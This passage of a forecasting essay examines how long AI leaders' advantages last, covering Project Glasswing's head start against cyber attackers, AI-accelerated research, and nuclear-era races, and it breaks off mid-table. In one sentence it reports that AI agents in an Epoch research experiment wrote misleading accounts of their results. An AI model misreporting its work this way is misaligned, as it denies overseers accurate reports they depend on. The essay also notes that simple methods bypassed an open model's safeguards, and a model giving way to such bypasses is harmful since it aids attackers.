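Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected the ability to spread soon, possibly to developers who would be less careful with it.

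Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to use the time before that happened. Eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model to repair their own software and the open-source programs that much of the internet runs on. More than 40 other organizations did too, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 more organizations, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

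Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, an attacker who later gets a similar model can't use that flaw against them. The value of the head start therefore depended on how many fixes users installed before it ended, and nobody knew when that would be.

### Four forecasts

Anthropic gave no date in April. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, now at the security company Corridor, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he said, every ransomware gang would be able to find and exploit bugs without leaving traces for the police.

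Lambert gave a wider range the same week. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he estimated that, for AI in general, open models usually reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after a closed lab has it internally. He said he didn't know how well this range would apply to hacking, because he didn't know how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos Preview.

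In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The head of Z.ai said the same month that his company would have one before the first quarter of 2027.

| Forecaster | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos | Open models match closed ones at finding bugs | About October 2026 |
| Lambert | An open model reproduces what a closed lab has | August 2026 to August 2027 |
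| Anthropic | Many other companies have models of this class | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Z.ai's chief | Z.ai has such a model | By the end of 2026 |

The dates in Lambert's row run from February 24, when Anthropic's staff first got an early version of the model.

### OpenAI, three weeks later

The first challenge came from another American company, OpenAI. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in three of ten. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some shorter hacking puzzles. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

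The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5's total was now three. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

Two equally good models could easily differ by this much with only ten attempts each. But other tests also put Mythos Preview ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

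Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked equal at first. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. In the British institute's set of shorter problems, for instance, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them.

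So OpenAI was the first to follow Anthropic past one threshold, finishing the 32-step attack at most three weeks later. But it had not matched the model that Anthropic was actually withholding.

### GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, much as in Project Glasswing. On August 28, Z.ai released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them.

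Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this work by letting it practice on security tasks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes, so Z.ai had skipped the longest part of training. Other Chinese developers were also improving quickly. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 32 percent for Kimi K3, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's main reported result was that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence that Z.ai had caught up. CyberGym gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks it to make the program crash, and Epoch AI already suspected in June that the best models were close to the highest score the test allows. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other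 security and coding tests.

Better evidence came from Anthropic in September, when Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. They wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple methods also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

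Anthropic competes with Z.ai and supports export controls on China, so it has a reason to stress the danger of a Chinese open model. But it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a rival has nearly matched it. CAISI had published its own assessment on September 17, judging GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

GLM-5.3 had more trouble with longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. Some of those were newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview on multi-stage attacks.

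### How long the window was

The answer ranges from about three weeks to six months, depending on when we start the clock and whom we count as a rival.

| Event that closes the window | Days since staff got an early version (February 24) | Days since the announcement (April 7) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reports that GPT-5.5 can finish the 32-step attack | 65 | 23 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 171 | 129 |
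| Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights | 185 | 143 |

The first row matters for Anthropic as a business, because OpenAI competes for the same customers. It matters much less for Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The partners were racing to finish their repairs before attackers had a model that nobody could monitor or switch off, so August 28 is the best date for the end of their head start.

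The window may have closed earlier. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the weaker GLM-5.2, released on June 16, was good enough to change how criminals work, because they could run it privately and use it at every stage of an attack. If he is right, the important threshold was lower than Mythos Preview's level, and attackers had a model that met it after only 70 days.

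The length of the window also depends on which skill we mean. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but Epoch AI could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws. In April, 21 major organizations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they disclosed 262 percent more. However, Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

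The programming library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But GPT-5.5 missed most of the Mythos-linked flaws in the rediscovery test described earlier. The window for finding flaws may therefore have been real in some programs but short or nonexistent in others.

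This makes the forecasts harder to score. Stamos was off by less than six weeks if GLM-5.3 closed the window, but his forecast was about finding bugs, the skill where it is least clear that a gap existed. Lambert was only just right, since his range began six months after a closed lab has a capability, and the weights came out six months and a few days after Anthropic's staff got the early version. Z.ai beat its chief's deadline by four months.

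Anthropic's June forecast is still undecided, because it was about many companies and its earliest date has only just arrived. The forecast by scaling01 of roughly nine to eleven months is also undecided, because it was about general ability, and a model trained for security work can catch up on hacking much sooner than on everything else.

### What the time bought

Defenders found far more flaws than they could repair. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier.

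Progress was slower on open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By then Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

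Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers it would not explain. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on that point, though not on exploits.

The backlog remained after the window closed. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 open-source flaws of all kinds by November 2 and knew of 629 repairs, or about 12 percent. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published a week later by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings.

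The two figures come from the same records. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. Dividing by all 37,966 findings also makes the result look worse than it is, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of them. People have to check the findings first, which Anthropic calls the step that limits the pace. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its tone.

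Even the higher count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes outnumber all those marked as fixed on Anthropic's list. The head start therefore probably helped companies that could search and repair their own code much more than it helped volunteers. But no one outside the partner companies can count the repairs they made to their own products, so the benefit could be much larger than the public figures suggest.

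VulnCheck had also warned that the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely it is that someone else will find the flaw first. Its numbers are consistent with this. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. A jump that sudden may partly reflect Anthropic updating its list in batches, so it doesn't measure the rate of rediscovery.

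Whether a few more months would have helped depends on how many flaws there are to find. Stamos described two possibilities to Platformer. In the hopeful one, AI can find a huge but finite number of flaws, so every repair brings defenders closer to fixing them all. In the other, each new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, so a head start with one model helps little against the next. Mozilla's experience fits the first better, since Mozilla found that Mythos Preview was as good as an elite researcher but did not discover entirely new kinds of flaw.

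On October 6, less than six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger program in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

### Whether the end of the window did harm

Lambert had argued in April that people were overstating the danger. He wrote that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed, and that few attackers would be able to run a model as large as Mythos Preview. He guessed that running it would take around 100 advanced chips and $10,000 a day, assuming it had 8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, a twenty-fifth as many, so this obstacle turned out to be much smaller than he expected.

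Even so, his main point seemed to hold up at first. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden break.

Lambert was judging a release in April by what happened after a release in August, which leaves a gap in the argument because defenders had already had Mythos Preview for almost five months by then. The quiet September could mean that the danger was always small or that the most important repairs were finished in time. The slow progress on open-source software counts against the second explanation, but companies' private repairs could support it.

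A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. People online called it "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft.

Lambert (2026) revisited his claim on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by it, but he was "nervous about it" and stressed that he was not a security expert. He admitted that "fine" undersold the trouble for anyone who had not expected turbulence, and that he should have given more credit to the AI safety people who had predicted it. He still thought others had exaggerated, and cited the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile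 states got the model.

The October disclosures do not show that GLM-5.3 caused harm. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, and defenders now had several strong models to search with, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai said it had used to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. An attacker also has to do more than find a flaw, as Lambert points out, and most of the other steps take time and can fail.

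One of the few figures on actual attacks comes from VulnCheck, which reports that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. We would also expect a low number if the flaws were repaired before attackers could use them, and the count leaves out any flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret.

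So far the evidence fits a difficult period for the people who maintain and defend software better than it fits the disaster Wiblin described. But it covers only the first three months after the weights came out, and attackers who are using GLM-5.3 well have good reason to keep quiet about it.

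## When AI speeds up the search itself

Claude Mythos Preview mattered to defenders because of what it could do to their software, while a model that is good at AI research matters because any developer that has it can reach the next capability sooner. If all developers have such a model, they repeat each other's discoveries faster and the window before rivals catch up shrinks, but if only the leader has one, the others continue at the old pace and the lead can grow. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating their research first, which gives them a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

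### Rediscovery with AI

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in September 2026 that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. Rivals learn less from such a rumor than from news that a method works, because it shows only that somebody thinks the problem is worth attacking. That used to be too little to act on, because a mathematician would have had to give up months of other work. If an attempt takes much less time with AI, rivals can start catching up before the leader has any result.

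Tao worried that mathematicians would respond by no longer sharing promising directions. Rivals would then have fewer hints to work from, which might partly offset the speedup in rediscovery.

His remark is an expert's impression, not a count. The duplicate reports of Linux flaws in April 2026, often only days apart, are better documented. AI companies have also independently reached about the same level within weeks of each other. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. Gemini 3 Pro took the record on November 18, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed it after 23 days. OpenAI's margin was only about two points each time, so it is safer to say that it drew level. It must have been working on both models well before Google released its own. But these cases show how close the companies already were, and AI may have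 contributed little to them.

Epoch AI has also tested directly whether AI can rediscover a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. The experiment compared their results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

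On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Both also wrote misleading accounts of their results.

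Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. Fable 5 also failed to match them when the researchers gave it the paper's text. So a rival with the leader's idea and a capable model may still need skilled people to make the idea work.

This was one task, and the agents worked alone. A team of good researchers using the same models would presumably have done better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, but notes that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. We should therefore expect AI to shorten windows in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a proof, and in hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, before it shortens them for new training methods.

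### Calendar time and progress time

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, one six months behind the other. The leader then builds a model that makes its research six times as fast. By the time the follower reaches that level six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken three years at the old pace.

The follower is still six months behind in calendar time, but the gap has grown from six months to three years in progress time, which is how long the same advance would have taken at the old pace.

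The length of the window depends on when the follower also speeds up. The table shows where both developers stand one year after the leader speeds up. It assumes that if the follower speeds up at all, its research also becomes six times as fast, and that both developers then keep their pace.

| When the follower speeds up | Gap in progress time | Lag | Window for the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
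| On the same day as the leader | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| On reaching the same level, six months later | 3 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| Never | 5.5 years | 11 months | 5.5 years |

A follower could speed up on the same day as the leader if the leader sold it access to the new model. Its lag would then shrink from six months to one month. A follower that has to build its own model is like the trailing car in Kokotajlo's analogy of identical cars on a highway ramp, where the distance between the cars grows but the gap in time stays the same.

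If the follower never speeds up, the lag becomes badly misleading, because the window is six times as long.

Two developers with the same AI would not be equally fast. Cotra (2026) explains why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Better methods depend on researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times the labor.

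Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. On this estimate, researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. By the same square-root rule, a rival with the same AI labor but a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its methods about a third as fast.

### How fast the leaders are moving

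The most direct evidence on a leader's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

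At 1.9 times the old pace, a follower six months behind trails by a little over eleven months of progress at the old pace. This is much less than the three years in the example, but almost double the calendar gap.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation it offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

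The blogger nostalgebraist gives a third explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. The industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice, so Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) about a year later. Its speed-up would then be the result of catching up, not of AI accelerating research. Anthropic is also rumored to have reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in two weeks. If that is true as well, Anthropic had the method early but took a year to get the full benefit.

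Epoch AI's analysis fits the view that training methods matter a great deal. Progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up around when reasoning models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at those conditions.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

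A sevenfold change in loss does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Conversely, the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break matching the one in loss. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

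The break may also be a one-time gain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model at the start of the break in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

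If gw is right, the curve will flatten again once OpenAI uses up its backlog. If AI is driving the progress, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. Another year of data would help distinguish these explanations, although a large increase in compute could also keep the curve steep.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

A leader's research can speed up without anyone outside knowing, because its staff work with its newest internal model while rivals can buy only what it has released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code the company's staff produce and marks the dates when Mythos Preview became available internally and when it was released. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

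In November, Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models made them about twelve times as productive. Earlier reports of this kind were doubtful. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was speeding up the company's staff even fourfold.

OpenAI's loss data include an internal model it had not released. Cotra and Denain plotted the model but left it out of their trend, and Mowshowitz notes that it is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. Rivals know about it only because OpenAI chose to publish. Pachocki acknowledges that the data show competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

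Anthropic had been more guarded the month before, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check the main reasons for METR's conclusions. The redactions also indicate that Anthropic believes its rivals could use what METR saw.

Public statements can lag behind what a company believes privately. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

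Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Companies define these thresholds differently, so this is weak evidence that Google is behind. A rival that relied on such documents could easily misjudge the gap by several months in either direction.

### Which effect is stronger so far

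Among the largest American companies, the evidence moderately favors faster rediscovery by rivals over a widening gap between them and the leader. If METR is right, Anthropic had been progressing at about twice its old pace for a year by October 2026. Yet that month its Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Mantell and Stewart reported. Google was close behind. If only one company had an advantage, a visible gap should have opened by then, unless that company was withholding its best models.

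Developers with much less compute appear to be losing ground in progress time. The best open-weight models have trailed the leaders by roughly the same range of months since late 2024, and if the leaders have nearly doubled their pace, the same number of months now represents more progress. This resembles the follower in the table that speeds up when it reaches the same level. This evidence is weaker because it depends on METR's uncertain estimate and on comparisons between different tests.

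No public evidence resembles the bottom row of the table, where the leader accelerates and the follower never does. But the first sign of such a lead would probably be in a model that a company had not released, so the public record is better evidence about the first half of 2026 than about who is ahead in December.

### When the expected date moves

Faster research also means that someone is likely to build transformative AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its estimates several times in 2026. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

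In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

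Less than three months later, METR's report led them to make a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at less than 4 percent. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

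The new date is less certain than the forecasters' agreement suggests. Their simple extrapolations run from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and one version of their full model gives a median of February 2027. These methods share much of the same evidence, so they could all be wrong together. METR's report was the largest single influence, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the overall picture but says the forecast could fail because of errors in the estimates or unforeseen bottlenecks, among other reasons.

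A revision this large can leave too little time for a plan that was sensible when it began. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, a little over 28 months away. A two-year program begun then to solve a safety problem or set up an international inspectorate would have had a fair chance of finishing in time. If the researcher arrives during 2027, the same program will be at least seven months late. AI could speed up the safety research, but it is less likely to speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

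Chip controls also lose some of their value if they take years to work. A rule that delays a rival's next model by six months could still matter a great deal in 2027, but a policy meant to hold back a country's chip industry over a decade could not. An early date also leaves less time to improve security. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and maybe the model itself. The leader's window could then be very short even if no rival was close to building such a model itself.

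If transformative AI arrives later than expected, more rivals have time to catch up. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, three extra years would cut it about 23-fold, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $44 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A leader that had planned for two or three serious rivals could face many more. The increase would be smaller if the delay happened because transformative AI needed far more compute than expected, since fewer developers could then afford it.

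## Rivals nobody expected and rivals who were not there

A leader that plans around two or three rivals may be wrong about how many there are or who they are. Governments made both mistakes with nuclear weapons. That history begins with a physicist who worried about rivals six years before he had any.

### Szilárd and the neutron results

In 1933 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian who had just fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another atom, and the energy released would grow enormously. He did not know which element would behave this way. He took out a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to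 Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists received the proposal coolly. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

In January 1939 Szilárd, now in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium atom. The next question was whether a splitting atom releases neutrons, and how many. On February 2 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy.

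Joliot's French group concluded that others would publish first if it waited, but only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. In March, Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had asked their journal to hold their papers back.

Szilárd and his friends tried once more, cabling Paris a plan under which physicists would send papers to journals to establish who was first, but delay the printing and pass copies among trusted laboratories. Leading British physicists agreed. Joliot's group answered that the idea was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in February. That report was about a different and harmless effect, so the group had overestimated the competition. On April 22 the French published their estimate that each fission releases three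 to four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The paper helped create competitors, because physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments and both countries began official research.

Katja Grace studied the episode in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* to find out whether one person's foresight had reduced the danger. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes her conclusions, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. Szilárd had more success persuading colleagues to withhold results, which she thinks probably slowed the German project.

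The best example comes from 1940, when Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd suggested keeping the measurement secret, but Columbia did so. German physicists then measured carbon's absorption wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Grace doubts the delay mattered much, because the German program fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

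### The German bomb

The Allies had evidence to support their fear of a German bomb. German chemists had discovered fission. According to HistoryNet, Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States and had quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant that the Allies had damaged. Beyond that, the Allies had only fragments of intelligence. Preston (2017) writes that this uncertainty, along with fear of the worst case, led the Allies to assume that Germany was trying to build a bomb.

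Germany decided against a full program in June 1942. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) explains that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The work would also have taken materials and labor from other weapons. German research continued on a small scale. The first American reactor started up in December 1942, so the United States spent most of the money for its bomb after the rival it feared had given up on a full program.

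The Allies found out two years later, in November 1944, when an American intelligence team called Alsos captured papers from German physicists in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, heard much the same from a British colleague that autumn and resigned, the only scientist to do so. The others carried on while the intended target shifted from Germany to Japan, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

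Belfield thinks the error brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because a government at peace would have struggled to justify the cost. That estimate is speculative. The effect of the scientists' early warnings is also uncertain. Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Serious American funding came only in late 1941, after British urging.

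### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. American intelligence could follow the test flights but could not see the factories or most of the places where the missiles might be deployed, so it based its forecasts on what the Soviet Union seemed able to build and would presumably want. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the forecast figures.

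| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles in 1961 and the United States about forty. American intelligence eventually concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. They probably could have built many more, so the forecasters mainly misjudged Soviet intentions.

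The analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for Soviet missile sites did not show that there were none. That reasoning is sound when nobody has searched the country, but it weakens as the search goes on. In April 1960 an American interagency working group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. The official estimate was still largely unchanged that November, when Americans elected John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap. Spy planes and satellites eventually settled the matter. The missile gap was a product of ignorance, as Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

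The United States had meanwhile started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Belfield estimates that the mistake brought the building and stockpiling of these missiles forward by around five years. He adds that the United States did not slow down after it learned the truth.

### What it is worth to know

Belfield's lesson for AI from the German bomb and the missile gap is that people should be highly confident a rival has a crash program before they advocate or join one, and that information about whether it does is very valuable. He worries that AI experts will someday persuade a government to sprint toward AGI against an opponent that isn't sprinting, with the safety problems still unsolved.

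One reader replied that this is hindsight. In 1941 nobody could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, so the Allies were right to build one. Belfield largely agrees and calls the early decisions defensible.

A simple calculation shows why both can be right. Suppose a government puts the chance of a rival program at 20 percent and thinks that losing a real race would be ten times as bad as running a needless one. It should race, because a 20 percent chance of losing 10 is worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 1. But the race would probably be needless, so the government should also put a lot of effort into finding out whether the rival exists. The calculation changes once the government knows. Belfield's case is strongest for 1944 and 1961, when the Americans had the answer and kept building anyway.

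Another reader objected that Belfield had picked two cases that both support him. Belfield replied that he meant them as a warning and was not claiming that overestimating rivals is more common than underestimating them. The most famous case of underestimating a rival happened between his two cases.

### The Soviet bomb

After the war, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts.

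| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
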